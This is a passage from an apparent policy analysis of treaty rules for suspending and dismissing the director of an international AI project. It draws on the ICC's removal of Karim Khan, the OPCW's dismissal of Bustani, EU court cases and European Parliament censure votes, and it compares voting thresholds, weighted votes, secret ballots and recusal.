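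A lower standard of proof makes it easier to oust a cautious director on a false charge, but her main protection would be the panel's independence and the narrow grounds for removal. Most of those grounds concern acts that leave records, such as ignoring a pause order, so the panel should seldom have to choose between one person's word and another's. The treaty must state the standard, because a tribunal might otherwise apply the strictest one.

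Even "more likely than not" is too high a standard of proof for an emergency. The members may need to act when the chance that an allegation is true is as low as one in ten. No respectable panel would treat that as proof, so the members need a power to suspend the director.

### Suspending the director

Khan remained in charge for more than a year after the first report and for nearly seven months after the allegations became public. He had been on leave for over a year when the Bureau suspended him, and according to *ICC chief prosecutor suspended amid sex abuse claims*, the decision would probably have little practical effect on the court.

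From 2002, the court's rules allowed suspension if an allegation was "sufficiently serious", but the original rule did not specify who could order it. The amended rules let the Bureau suspend a Prosecutor on full pay. Khan said in a television interview that his suspension broke the court's procedures (*ICC prosecutor Khan says his suspension violated procedures*, The Straits Times, 2026). Seatzu (2026), a law professor, also thinks the Bureau acted without an established procedure after the judges had found the investigation inconclusive.

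When the Bureau announced the suspension, it emphasized that this did not indicate the final outcome. The assurance was not very convincing, because the Bureau referred the case to the Assembly the same day. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev (2026), in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?*, infer from the referral that the Bureau had already found serious misconduct. A suspension looks more neutral if it comes early, before those ordering it have formed a view of the case.

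An AI project could assign the power to suspend its director in several ways. Suspension by the whole governing board has the most authority, but the board may take a week to meet, and the director may hear about the meeting and destroy evidence. A single official could act within minutes, but could also be bribed or threatened. If every complaint led to automatic suspension, anyone could suspend the director by filing one.

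A combination seems best. The inspector and three board members from different countries could suspend the director immediately if there were reasonable grounds to suspect one of the listed acts. The suspension would lapse after seven days unless the full board confirmed it. A confirmed suspension would lapse after 90 days unless the panel extended it, which it could do once, for a fixed period. The director would learn of the suspension only when it took effect, and would have a right to reply before the board voted.

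These limits do not prevent the most tempting abuse, which is suspending the director to push through a decision she opposes. Suppose Moreau is blocking a release that two large contributors want. Within three days, they arrange an accusation, persuade the others to suspend her, and get the acting director to release the model. She returns a week later with her reputation intact, but the model is already public.

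The treaty should therefore freeze the decisions that a suspended director had refused to approve. During the suspension, nobody could release that model, publish its weights or loosen a safety limit that she had kept in place. The members would then have much less reason to invent an accusation. The drawback is that an honest investigation might delay a safe and useful release by three months. The panel could allow an exception when waiting would be dangerous.

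### Who acts as head meanwhile

When Khan went on leave, deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang took over. They remained in charge after his removal (So, 2026, *International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor pushed out over misconduct claims*). The member states are unlikely to elect a successor before 2027, so the deputies will probably run the office for at least 19 months (Reuters, in Prothom Alo, *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*).

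The arrangement seems to have worked. FIDH says every investigation continued in Khan's absence, although outsiders cannot easily check this because much of the work is confidential. The deputies also had some legitimacy of their own, since the member states had elected both from candidates Khan proposed.

A deputy is the obvious choice for an AI project too, because they already know the systems and can take over within the hour. But the deputy may have helped with the misconduct or encouraged a false complaint to get the top job. An outsider avoids both problems but would need weeks to learn what the project is doing. A committee of deputies is safer for irreversible decisions, because all of them would have to approve, but dangerous if they disagree during an emergency.

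The plenary body could approve an ordered list of three acting directors each year. The post would go to the first person on the list whom the inspector was not investigating. The acting director could not become the next permanent director. This ban would remove much of the incentive to scheme against Moreau, but it may also discourage the best deputies from joining the list, so the members might apply it only to vacancies that follow a suspension or dismissal.

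The ban on promotion deals with the conflict of interest of a deputy who has reported the director. Skipping that deputy too would do more harm, because it would penalize honest reporting.

### Whether members may overrule the judges

The most bitter dispute in the Khan case was over the Bureau's decision to continue after the judges' advice. Khan's lawyers said political representatives had replaced the view of an independent judicial panel with their own. Middle East Eye describes the majority as predominantly western and European, though it also included Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

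FIDH answers that the judges' opinion was advisory from the start. While the case was under way, the member states also considered giving future panels broader powers but chose a purely advisory model. The procedure for the court's ordinary staff is similar. An advisory board gives its opinion, and the Prosecutor or Registrar often departs from it.

The lawyers also disagree about what the new rules allow. Laucci reads them as letting the Bureau reassess how serious the misconduct found by the judges was, but not find misconduct where the judges had found none. FIDH relies on an Assembly rule that lets the Bureau recommend removal, if it gives reasons, even after advice that the facts "establish no misconduct". Laucci acknowledges this wording, but argues that the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence rank higher and do not support it.

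FIDH has the stronger argument on the text, because the Assembly's rule describes exactly what happened. But a sentence stating whether the panel's finding binds the members would have prevented the dispute.

#### The hearing and the vote

Khan's lawyer, Tayab Ali, said the Assembly excluded Khan from the session and did not let him make submissions, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). The session took place in New York, reportedly because every member state has diplomats there. Laucci objects that US sanctions prevented Khan from attending.

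The Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, told the closing meeting that the states had fully respected Khan's right to due process. She listed the documents they had considered, including his submissions to the judges and to the Bureau (United Nations, *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*, automatic transcript).

Both accounts can be true. The governments could read what Khan had written earlier, but according to his lawyer, he could not respond to the Bureau's final decision in front of the people about to vote on it. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev had argued in June that he should be able to address all 125 states, not only the 21 in the Bureau. An AI treaty should guarantee the director a full hearing before the panel and a chance to address the plenary body, by video if the host country will not admit her.

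Accounts differ on the majority needed to remove the prosecutor. UN News' *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (2026) calls it a simple majority, but Article 46 of the court's treaty requires an absolute majority of the member states, or 63 votes. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev think two-thirds of the Assembly members present and voting first had to find that he had committed serious misconduct. FIDH describes only the vote on removal, and says that a vote against removal would have sent the case back to the Bureau for a lesser penalty.

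At the start of the session, Sierra Leone proposed a motion that would have made removal harder, but it failed (Quell, Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*). Kaukoranta then announced a single figure, 82 states, for both the finding and the removal. If the reported number of votes against is right, 82 was enough on either reading. A closer vote could have left the court with two people claiming to be in charge of prosecutions.

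### Leaving the decision to a court

The European Union allows judges to dismiss some of its most senior officials. The Court of Justice can compulsorily retire a European Commissioner who is guilty of serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job. Either the Commission or the Council, where the national governments sit, can request this. A request to retire a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board must come from the board itself or the bank's Governing Council. National governments cannot start the case, which protects board members who set interest rates that governments dislike.

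National authorities can dismiss the heads of the national central banks, but only on the same two grounds, and the Court can review the decision. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery, and barred him from carrying out his duties. Latvia argued that a temporary ban was not a dismissal, so the Court had no power to review it.

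The Court disagreed in its *Rimšēvičs* judgment of February 2019. It reasoned that a government could otherwise use temporary bans that nobody at EU level could review to pressure a governor, or to remove one in practice. It annulled the ban because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct. The Court did not decide whether Rimšēvičs had taken bribes, and Latvia remained free to prosecute him.

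The country that hosts an AI project could use the same tactic by arresting the director and then granting bail on condition that she stay away from the data centres. The treaty should treat any such ban as a suspension, with the same time limit, freeze on blocked decisions and duty to show evidence to the panel. The host government might say its evidence is secret, so some people on the roster would need clearance to see it.

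A court is harder to pressure than a committee of governments, but it is usually slow. The *Rimšēvičs* judgment took about a year. In 2006, seven years after Édith Cresson had left office as a Commissioner, the Court found that she had breached her duties by favouring an acquaintance for a job. No existing court has power over the director of an AI project, and judges are badly placed to decide whether the members can still work with someone who has committed a minor breach.

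The better arrangement requires two decisions. The panel would decide whether the director had committed one of the listed acts. The members would vote on whether to dismiss her for that act only if the panel found that she had committed it. Laucci proposes much the same for the International Criminal Court and points out that a group of independent experts recommended it in 2020.

Under this rule, the 82 governments that voted against Khan would have had to keep him after the judges' opinion. This is a serious objection to the rule, because many of them evidently believed the evidence. The objection would be weaker if the panel could question witnesses and order further investigation, because a finding of "not proved" would then mean more than that the file was incomplete.

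The panel would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days from the suspension. If it missed the deadline, a second panel from the roster could take over while the director remained suspended for one more month.

### Review after the vote

Khan's lawyer promised to challenge the dismissal by every legal means available. On 2 September, Laucci still described an appeal as something that Khan "might decide to lodge". The Administrative Tribunal normally allows 90 days to file a complaint, so the deadline probably fell in late October. The Tribunal publishes its judgments but usually not the complaints it receives, so the public may not learn of a case for some time.

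It is also unclear whether the Tribunal could hear an appeal. FIDH explains that the court's rules on appeals to the Tribunal cover only staff. The Tribunal has accepted complaints from the court's judges about their terms of appointment, but expressly left open whether a Prosecutor could challenge a removal. The Bustani judgment favours Khan because the Tribunal reviewed a dismissal by a plenary body in that case. According to an article that the Lemkin Institute reposted, Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, thought before Khan's dismissal that an appeal would have considerable prospects of success.

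If Khan won, the court might already have a new Prosecutor, and Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev doubt that reinstatement would be practical by then. The court's investigators had warned the member states in March 2023 to consider what would happen if the Tribunal overruled a removal, but the rules still do not settle that question.

An AI treaty can rule out review, which gives certainty but leaves a wronged director without a remedy. It can allow reinstatement, which might put two people in a position to command the same AI systems. Or it can limit the tribunal to awarding money, which would not have deterred the members who wanted Moreau's model released.

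The third option becomes acceptable if an independent panel has to rule before the vote. The director would then have a judge's protection while it could still affect who runs the project, and a tribunal could deal with pay and damages afterwards. The treaty should void any vote the members hold without the necessary finding from the panel. It should also require the head of the roster to confirm within two days whether the panel made that finding, so that nobody has to wait a year for a court to settle who the director is.

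## Setting the vote needed to remove

Suppose the panel finds that Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, hid a serious safety incident. The members must then vote on whether to dismiss her. If the treaty requires "a two-thirds majority" without defining it, they may disagree about how many votes that is, because two-thirds of the votes cast can be far fewer than two-thirds of the members.

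In 2002, accounts differed on the vote the OPCW needed to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. Two weeks before the vote, his special assistant said that two-thirds of the whole membership would have to support a dismissal. Other reports put the threshold at two-thirds of those present and voting, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). The Conference applied the second rule and removed Bustani, who would have kept his job under the first.

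### Six voting rules

In the table below, F is the number of members voting for dismissal, A is the number voting against, and N is the number entitled to vote. W is the share of the total voting weight held by the members voting for dismissal.

| Rule | Dismissal passes when | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast | F ≥ 2/3 × (F + A) | None |
| Absolute majority | F > N/2 | Same as a vote against |
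| Two-thirds of all members | F ≥ 2/3 × N | Same as a vote against |
| Weighted majority | W > 1/2 | Same as a vote against |
| Double majority | F > N/2 and W > 1/2 | Same as a vote against |
| Consensus | A = 0 | None |

Drafters can vary these. The IMF's board, for example, counts only the weight of the votes cast, so abstentions have no effect there.

Two-thirds of the votes cast is often easier to reach than an absolute majority of the members, even though the fraction is larger. It requires more votes only if more than three-quarters of the members vote for or against, because two-thirds of three-quarters is one-half. When many members abstain or stay away, a small group can supply the two-thirds.

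### Two dismissals under different rules

The next table applies three of the rules to the votes on Bustani and on Karim Khan, the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. It includes the earlier no-confidence motion against Bustani in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council.

| | Bustani, Council | Bustani, Conference | Khan, Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 17, 5, 18 | 48, 7, 43 | 82, 13, 15 |
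| All members | 41 | 145 | 125 |
| Needed for two-thirds of votes cast | 15 (passes) | 37 (passes) | 64 (passes) |
| Needed for an absolute majority | 21 (fails) | 73 (fails) | 63 (passes) |
| Needed for two-thirds of all members | 28 (fails) | 97 (fails) | 84 (fails) |

All three motions won more than three-quarters of the votes cast, but none had the support of two-thirds of the members. In the Conference, 48 states voted to remove Bustani. They cast 87 percent of the votes, but made up just under half of the 98 states that voted or abstained and a third of all the parties to the treaty.

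The Council's motion failed, but Disarmament Diplomacy reported that it had passed, and an American official said Bustani had lost. A failed motion can still damage a head politically if most of the governments that took a side supported it.

Abstentions helped decide Bustani's dismissal, which would have failed if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no. In Khan's case, the choice between requiring two-thirds of the votes cast and requiring an absolute majority hardly mattered. So many states took a side that the two rules required almost the same number of votes, and 86 percent of the votes cast went against him.

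Khan would have kept his post under the rule that protects the court's judges. Removing a judge requires a recommendation from two-thirds of the other judges, then the votes of two-thirds of all the member states. The 82 votes to remove Khan were two short of the 84 needed under that rule. *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* (Einarsen, 2026) argues that the Prosecutor is more important to the court than any single judge and should have similar protection.

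Einarsen argues persuasively for the recommendation, which forces governments to convince somebody outside politics. The case for the higher vote is weaker, because two more votes in favour would have been very little evidence of whether Khan was guilty, and a threshold of 84 protects both guilty and innocent prosecutors.

#### Members who have not paid

Many organizations take away the vote of members that fall too far behind on their dues. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists 113 states as taking part, but only 100 appear in the record of the vote on Bustani, including two listed as absent. Unpaid dues probably explain most of the other 13, since the Conference had a list of members in arrears. Their votes would not have changed the result, because the motion would still have had 71 percent if all 13 had voted against it.

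Several states reportedly paid their debts in the last days or hours before the vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay some of these debts in return for support, which an American official denied. Whether or not the story was true, a rule that lets members regain their votes by paying during the campaign makes such an offer possible.

The International Criminal Court had 11 states in arrears when its members met to decide on Khan. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening session, the Assembly gave a waiver to every state that had asked for one and still needed it. Under an absolute majority, these waivers can only help the side that wants removal, because the number of votes required stays at 63 and a vote against removal has the same effect as not voting.

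An AI project could avoid these disputes by fixing the list of voters on the day the panel receives the case. Members that paid their arrears after that day would regain their vote only for later decisions. The treaty should also specify whether a member without a vote still counts in the total used to calculate the majority. If the court had left out all 11 states in arrears, an absolute majority would have fallen from 63 votes to 58.

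### Votes in proportion to money

Forethought's draft treaty for an international AI project distributes votes according to equity, or each member's ownership share. The United States would hold 52 percent. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be for countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other governments and companies.

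Most decisions would take a simple majority of this weighted vote. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would take two-thirds. The draft does not include a post of director, and dismissal is not on its list of major decisions. If the members created the post and changed nothing else, the United States could dismiss the director without any other member's vote.

A lawyer for the director could contest that. The list of major decisions includes enforcement of the project's agreements, and dismissing someone for breaking the treaty is arguably enforcement. The drafters probably meant enforcement against disobedient countries. Still, the outcome could depend on how the word is read, because the United States, with 52 percent of the vote, has enough votes for an ordinary decision but not for a major one.

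#### When two-thirds is not enough

Adding dismissal to the list of major decisions, which need a two-thirds vote, would not always stop the United States from dismissing the director alone, because companies that buy equity get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of those votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds.

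The draft also leaves unclear whether countries that have not joined could vote with their reserved 10 percent, since it gives them equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table shows the American share of the votes under each assumption, counting only equity that carries votes.

| Who buys the 23 percent | The reserved 10 percent votes | The reserved 10 percent does not vote |
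|---|---|---|
| Governments | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |

Small share sales can change who is able to dismiss the director. If the reserved equity carries votes, the United States reaches two-thirds only when companies own at least 22 of the 23 percentage points. If it does not, 12 points are enough. People negotiating a share sale to a technology company would not expect it to have this effect.

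The second row may also describe the project's first months. The draft provides for selling the 23 percent in stages, and unsold equity presumably has no vote. The United States could therefore have its greatest power over the director at the start, when the first director is choosing staff and setting the security rules.

Drafters could require two-thirds of all equity, including shares without votes. The American share would then stay at 52 percent regardless of who bought the rest, and the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from other governments. If companies held 23 points, those governments would have only 25 between them, so this rule would make dismissal difficult for everybody.

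#### The founders' vote

Forethought's summary of the proposal includes a second requirement for major decisions, the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this and requires only two-thirds of the weighted vote. The difference matters greatly to a director, because the founders' vote is the only part of the scheme that would reliably stop the United States from dismissing her alone. Under that rule, the United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block the dismissal.

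However, the founders' vote does not help remove a director whom the United States wants to keep. All the other shareholders together have at most 48 percent, so they cannot win even a simple majority without American support. If Moreau secretly gave American officials private access to a model, the other eight founders could not remove her even if they had proof. Forethought wants the project to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, but in this case its voting rules would fail to do so.

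A cap on the largest vote would help a little. Intelsat limited each governor to 40 percent of the vote. If the AI project did the same and gave the United States' excess votes to the other members, they would hold 60 percent. They could then remove the director by a simple weighted majority if more than five-sixths of their votes were in favor, but they could never reach two-thirds on their own. The United States would need just over 10 percentage points from its partners to remove a director by simple majority.

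It would be better to give each member one vote on dismissal and keep weighted voting for the budget and other ordinary business. With nine members, an absolute majority would be five, and no single government could dismiss or protect a director. If dozens of smaller states joined later, the treaty could require a majority of all members that includes a majority of the founders, much as the African Development Bank counts its African members separately.

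The American government might refuse to sign such a treaty. Forethought proposes a US majority because it thinks the project would otherwise be politically impossible, and the United States would host half the computing power. Its negotiators could reasonably ask why a country paying for half the project should have a ninth of the vote on who runs it. The best answer is that the members could vote only after an independent panel had found serious wrongdoing, so even all eight partners together could not remove an American director without that finding.

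### A council of two

Governments may prefer to jointly stop the development of superintelligence instead of building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. The agreement would create a body to oversee AI, but that body would have no AI project of its own.

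An Executive Council could recall the body's Director-General by consensus. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China, so either could block a recall. Majority voting would make no difference at that stage, since a majority of two members is both of them.

This rule protects well against the pressure that Bustani faced. A Director-General who angered the United States by inspecting an American data centre thoroughly could keep the job with Chinese support. But if the Director-General were covering up violations in China, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to withhold its consent to the removal.

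A deadlock would be less dangerous here than in a project that builds AI. The Director-General would have no powerful model to deploy, and the agreement lets the United States and China check each other's compliance independently. An American agency that found a secret training run could report it even if the Director-General didn't cooperate. Smaller countries without such agencies would depend much more on the Director-General's honesty.

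Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit other states with leverage over AI. Under consensus, each new member could veto a removal. If each member independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a justified recall, two members would agree 81 percent of the time, five members 59 percent and ten members 35 percent. A consensus rule that is workable for two members may therefore be close to useless for ten, although governments consult one another, which could raise or lower these figures.

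The council could keep consensus for appointments and use a different rule for recall. If a panel that both countries had accepted in advance found that the Director-General had falsified an inspection, either country's vote could be enough to remove them. The other country couldn't block the removal, but the country seeking it would still have to convince the panel first.

### How many votes the evidence justifies

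The number of votes a treaty should require depends partly on how sure the members need to be. The first section gave this level of certainty as O / (K + O), where O is the harm from acting against a sound director and K is the harm from leaving a dangerous one in place. Both harms are different for suspension than for removal, so the required certainty is different too.

If the members suspend a sound director, she returns after 90 days, and the freeze on decisions she had blocked limits what anyone can do in her absence. Leaving a dangerous director in charge for those 90 days could be disastrous. If that would be nine times as harmful as suspending a sound director, the members should suspend a director when the probability that she is dangerous is above 1/10.

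Removing a sound director does much more harm than suspending her, because she does not come back and her successors learn to be obedient. If that harm is 10, and putting a dangerous director back in charge would also do a harm of 10, removal requires a probability above one half that the director is dangerous. These numbers are illustrative, but wrongful suspension will nearly always do less harm than wrongful removal.

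To convert these probabilities into votes, imagine nine members who each study the evidence separately and judge correctly 70 percent of the time. Before anyone looks, the chance that the director is dangerous is 10 percent, so the odds are 1 to 9. Every member who favours action multiplies the odds by 7/3, and every member who opposes it divides them by 7/3. If k members are in favour, the odds become:

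(1/9) × (7/3)^(2k − 9)

An inspector's report or a panel's finding also changes the odds. The table uses assumed multipliers of 4 for a report against the director and 9 for a panel finding. When there are both, only the 9 applies, because the report and the finding use much of the same evidence.

| Members in favour, out of nine | Members' views alone | With the inspector's report | With the panel's finding |
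|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| 5 | 21% | 51% | 70% |
| 6 | 59% | 85% | 93% |

With an inspector and a panel, four votes are enough for suspension and five for removal. Without them, each would take one more vote. Suspension needs fewer votes because the members can accept a greater risk of being wrong about it than about removal.

The table also shows why a treaty should not combine a strict panel with a very high voting threshold. Once the panel has found against the director, five votes out of nine for removal imply a 70 percent probability that the director is dangerous. If the treaty required seven votes, three governments could keep a director who was probably dangerous in office.

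The model's weakest assumption is that the governments judge separately. Suppose six members vote to remove Moreau, but four of them are allies who follow one government's assessment. Those four votes provide only as much evidence as one, so there are three separate judgments in favour and three against. The probability stays at its initial 10 percent instead of rising to the 59 percent in the table. Governments also vote for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a model released. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy for either problem, since a large bloc can meet it and a small bloc can use it to protect a friend. An independent finding before the vote addresses both problems more directly.

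For an AI project of nine members, an absolute majority is therefore a sensible rule for removal after a finding by the panel. Everyone would know from the start that removal takes five votes, whatever the turnout. The disadvantage is that governments can protect a dangerous director by not attending. If three members were absent, five of the other six would have to agree. The treaty should allow remote voting and keep the ballot open for two or three days, so that a government has to make some effort to avoid the decision.

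### Making a suspension lapse

The International Criminal Court already requires far fewer votes for suspension than for removal. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev explain that the Bureau, its committee of 21 states, suspended Khan by two-thirds of the members present and voting. That required at most 14 votes, compared with the 63 needed to remove him.

Khan's suspension was to last until the Assembly's final decision, which came 46 days later. If the Assembly had been slow to meet, the same 14 states could have kept him out of office for much longer. A suspension with no end date may in effect remove an official without the larger vote that removal requires.

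The previous section proposed that a suspension should lapse after seven days unless the full board confirms it, which means the director's opponents have to find the votes. If the suspension instead continued until the board voted to end it, her supporters would have to find them. Suppose her return required the votes of five of the nine board members. If four voted for it and five abstained, she would remain suspended even though nobody had voted against it.

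Confirmation could require more votes for than against, with at least two-fifths of all members in favour. On a board of nine, a vote of four to three with two abstentions would be enough for confirmation but not for removal. Requiring only a majority of votes cast is risky for removal, as Bustani's case shows, but it suits an emergency, when one or two members may be unreachable or still waiting for instructions.

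The treaty should forbid a second suspension based on the same facts, because members who lost the confirmation vote might otherwise try again a week later. If the inspector finds new evidence, the procedure can start again, but the three members who request it should not be the same three who requested the first suspension. This would make a private campaign against the director harder while adding little difficulty in a real emergency.

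### Secret ballots

The OPCW's members voted by roll call on whether to remove Bustani, and the official report lists each state's vote. The Rome Statute (Public.Law's copy) requires a secret ballot and an absolute majority to remove the International Criminal Court's Prosecutor, and the same rules apply to electing one.

A secret ballot makes threats and bribes less useful, because a powerful government can't check how other states voted. In the 2002 roll call on Bustani, 44 percent of the states that took part abstained, compared with 14 percent in the secret vote on Khan. Governments may find it easier to take a side when their votes are secret, but the two cases are too different to prove it. The states judging Khan had a long investigation report, while those judging Bustani had little more than one government's complaints.

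Secrecy also hides governments' votes from people who have a right to know them. A parliament cannot make its foreign minister justify a vote to keep a dangerous director if the minister can deny having cast it. Secrecy would let governments promise support to both sides.

In practice, some details of secret votes become public. The Assembly's president announced only the 82 votes for Khan's removal, but diplomats supplied the other figures, according to *ICC members vote to dismiss embattled prosecutor Karim Khan*. Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor* reports that Norway voted for removal, which was surprising because its deputy foreign minister had urged states in June to respect the judges' opinion. Even more came out about the smaller Bureau's vote in April, as sources told Middle East Eye which governments had been in the majority.

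Votes would be harder to keep secret in an AI project with nine members than in a court with 125. A result of nine to nothing would reveal every member's vote. Weighted voting makes secrecy harder still, because the total can reveal which members voted in favor. Under Forethought's shares, no motion could pass without the United States, so announcing a dismissal would reveal the American vote.

Giving each member one vote solves most of that problem. The head of the panel's roster could count the ballots privately and announce only whether the motion reached five. The members should vote on paper, or on computers the project does not run, since a director with powerful AI systems might otherwise find out who voted against her.

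Unlike the removal vote, the vote to confirm a suspension should be public, and the three board members who ask for the suspension should sign their names and give their reasons. No panel has examined the accusation at that stage, so governments have the greatest opportunity to invent one. By the time of the removal vote, the panel has published its reasons, and the public can judge the result against them without knowing who voted which way.

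### Who should stay out of the vote

The two governments most involved in Bustani's dismissal both voted on it. According to the OPCW, the United States, which had proposed the motion, voted for it, and Brazil, his own country, voted against it. Excluding them would have changed the result from 48–7 to 47–6, or from 87 to 89 percent in favor.

A judge with such an interest would have to withdraw, which lawyers call recusal. Whether states do the same makes little difference in a large organization, but it can decide the outcome in a small one, especially when votes are weighted. If Forethought's project had an American director and excluded the United States from the vote, the remaining shares would be 15 points for the other founders, 10 for countries in good standing and 23 for whoever had bought the equity on sale. If the buyers were governments, they would hold 48 percent of the remaining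 votes, and the founders would have given control over the dismissal to states that joined after them.

Nationality is a weak reason for recusal, because a government may be loyal to a director from its own country or may dislike her for belonging to a rival party. Denying a vote to every government that complained would be worse, because it would punish members for reporting misconduct. A hostile government could also easily avoid the rule by asking an ally to submit the complaint.

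A member should lose its vote only if the panel finds that it took part in the director's misconduct. If Moreau gave one government a private copy of the model weights, that government should not help decide whether she stays. The panel would have to rule on the member's involvement together with the main accusation, so that nobody could challenge the list of voters afterwards.

The treaty should then remove the excluded member from N. Otherwise its forced absence would count as a vote for Moreau, which is probably how it would have voted. With nine members, excluding one leaves the requirement at five votes, because a majority of eight is also five. Excluding two lowers it to four. If the panel found that five or more members had been involved, four or fewer could vote, and it would be better for the panel to decide.

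## Other ways to end or limit a director's tenure

Under the rules proposed so far, the members of an AI project could remove Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, only after a panel found that she had committed a listed act. If she were merely careless, or if nobody trusted her any more, she could stay until the end of 2034. Members of other organizations have got rid of heads without formally dismissing them, by threatening a vote of no confidence, refusing them a second term or making it too hard for them to stay. Members can also keep a head in post but take away some of their powers.

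### Votes of no confidence

The European Parliament can force out the European Commission, the EU's executive body, by passing a motion of censure. *The European Parliament's powers* (Del Monte, 2024) explains that one-tenth of the members, currently 72, can propose one. They must give reasons but need not show that anyone broke a rule. The debate can begin 24 hours after the Parliament's president announces the motion, and the vote can follow 48 hours later. Both must take place by the end of the next plenary session.

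Article 234 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) sets two thresholds for a motion of censure against the European Commission. Two-thirds of the votes cast must favour the motion, and those votes must come from a majority of all members of the European Parliament, which is 361. The two-thirds threshold is harder to meet if 542 or more members vote for or against, and the majority threshold is harder if fewer do. The same rule at the OPCW would have kept José Bustani in office, because far fewer than a majority of all members voted to remove him.

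No censure motion has ever passed. The table shows the closest attempt, against Jacques Santer's Commission in 1999, and the four motions against Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission. The figures for the 2025 and 2026 votes come from Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), the European Parliament's *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission* and HowTheyVote.eu's *Motion of censure on the Commission* (2026).

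| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1999 | 232 | 293 | 27 | 44% |
| 10 July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| 9 October 2025, first motion | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| 9 October 2025, second motion | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| 22 January 2026 | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

According to Sieps, a Swedish research institute, Parliament voted on only nine motions between 1979 and 2024, so the recent rate is about ten times as high. A motion needs only 72 signatures, which makes it an easy way to protest. To discourage repetition, Parliament's rules require twice as many signatures if members have voted on another motion in the previous two months. *Vote of confidence* (Genovese, 2025) notes that the process also stops if withdrawals leave the motion with signatures from fewer than a tenth of members. On a board of nine governments, persuading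 one supporter to withdraw could be enough to stop a motion.

The January 2026 censure motion was about the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. The EU signed the agreement on 17 January, and members debated the motion two days later (*EU Parliament kills censure motion against Commission over Mercosur deal*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The day before the censure vote, Parliament referred the agreement to the EU's Court of Justice by 334 votes to 324 (Euronews, 2026). Twice as many members voted for the referral as voted to remove the Commission.

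#### The fall of the Santer Commission

The Santer Commission resigned two months after surviving a censure vote in Parliament, which had refused to sign off the 1996 budget and complained of mismanagement. After the motion failed, Parliament called for a committee of independent experts, which had five weeks to examine a set of allegations. On 15 March 1999 the experts reported that the accusations of fraud against individual Commissioners were unfounded, but that the Commission had lost control of its administration. They wrote that it was becoming hard to find anyone there with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". All 20 Commissioners resigned to avoid a new motion, which would almost certainly have passed.

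Santer had failed to persuade the two Commissioners at the centre of the allegations, Édith Cresson and Manuel Marín, to resign individually. Parliament couldn't remove them either, because censure applies to the whole Commission. Four of the others who resigned returned in the next Commission. Today the Commission's president can make a single Commissioner resign, and Parliament can ask the president to do so, but Parliament still cannot censure an individual Commissioner. Del Monte reports that Parliament proposed a treaty change in 2023 that would allow this.

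If an AI project copied Article 234, members who distrusted Moreau would also have to dismiss her deputies, the people best able to take over the systems. Many members would hesitate to lose good deputies, which could keep a bad director in office. A collective vote would make sense for a project run by a committee, but a motion to remove a single director should name only that person.

A censured Commission also stays in office to deal with "current business" until its successors arrive, and the treaties do not clearly define what that covers. Santer's Commission stayed for about six months after resigning, although EU judges later held that its members had resigned voluntarily and not under the censure article. In an AI project, current business might include a training run that the director started the day before the vote, which is another reason to end her authority as soon as the vote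 passes.

The EU's foreign policy chief holds one post in the Commission and another under the national governments. After a censure, the EU treaty requires the chief to give up the Commission post, but lawyers disagree about whether the chief must also give up the other. Similarly, a director who also ran the company that built the project's models could lose the directorship and keep her access through the company, unless the project's treaty ended both jobs together.

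#### A warning with a deadline

In an AI project, a binding vote of no confidence would undo the protection a for-cause clause gives the director, so a milder version is more useful. In February 1997, after the mad cow disease crisis, the European Parliament threatened to censure the Commission unless it followed the recommendations of an inquiry. The Commission had six months to respond and largely did what Parliament asked.

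The members of an AI project could give such a warning to a careless director who had broken no rule. Suppose Moreau spends too little on security. A majority of the board could order her to fix four named weaknesses within 90 days. If she knowingly ignored the order, she would breach her duties, and the panel could treat that as serious misconduct. Hostile members might order her to do something impossible or to release a model. The power should therefore cover only security, testing and reporting, and the panel should consider whether she could have complied.

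### Declining to renew

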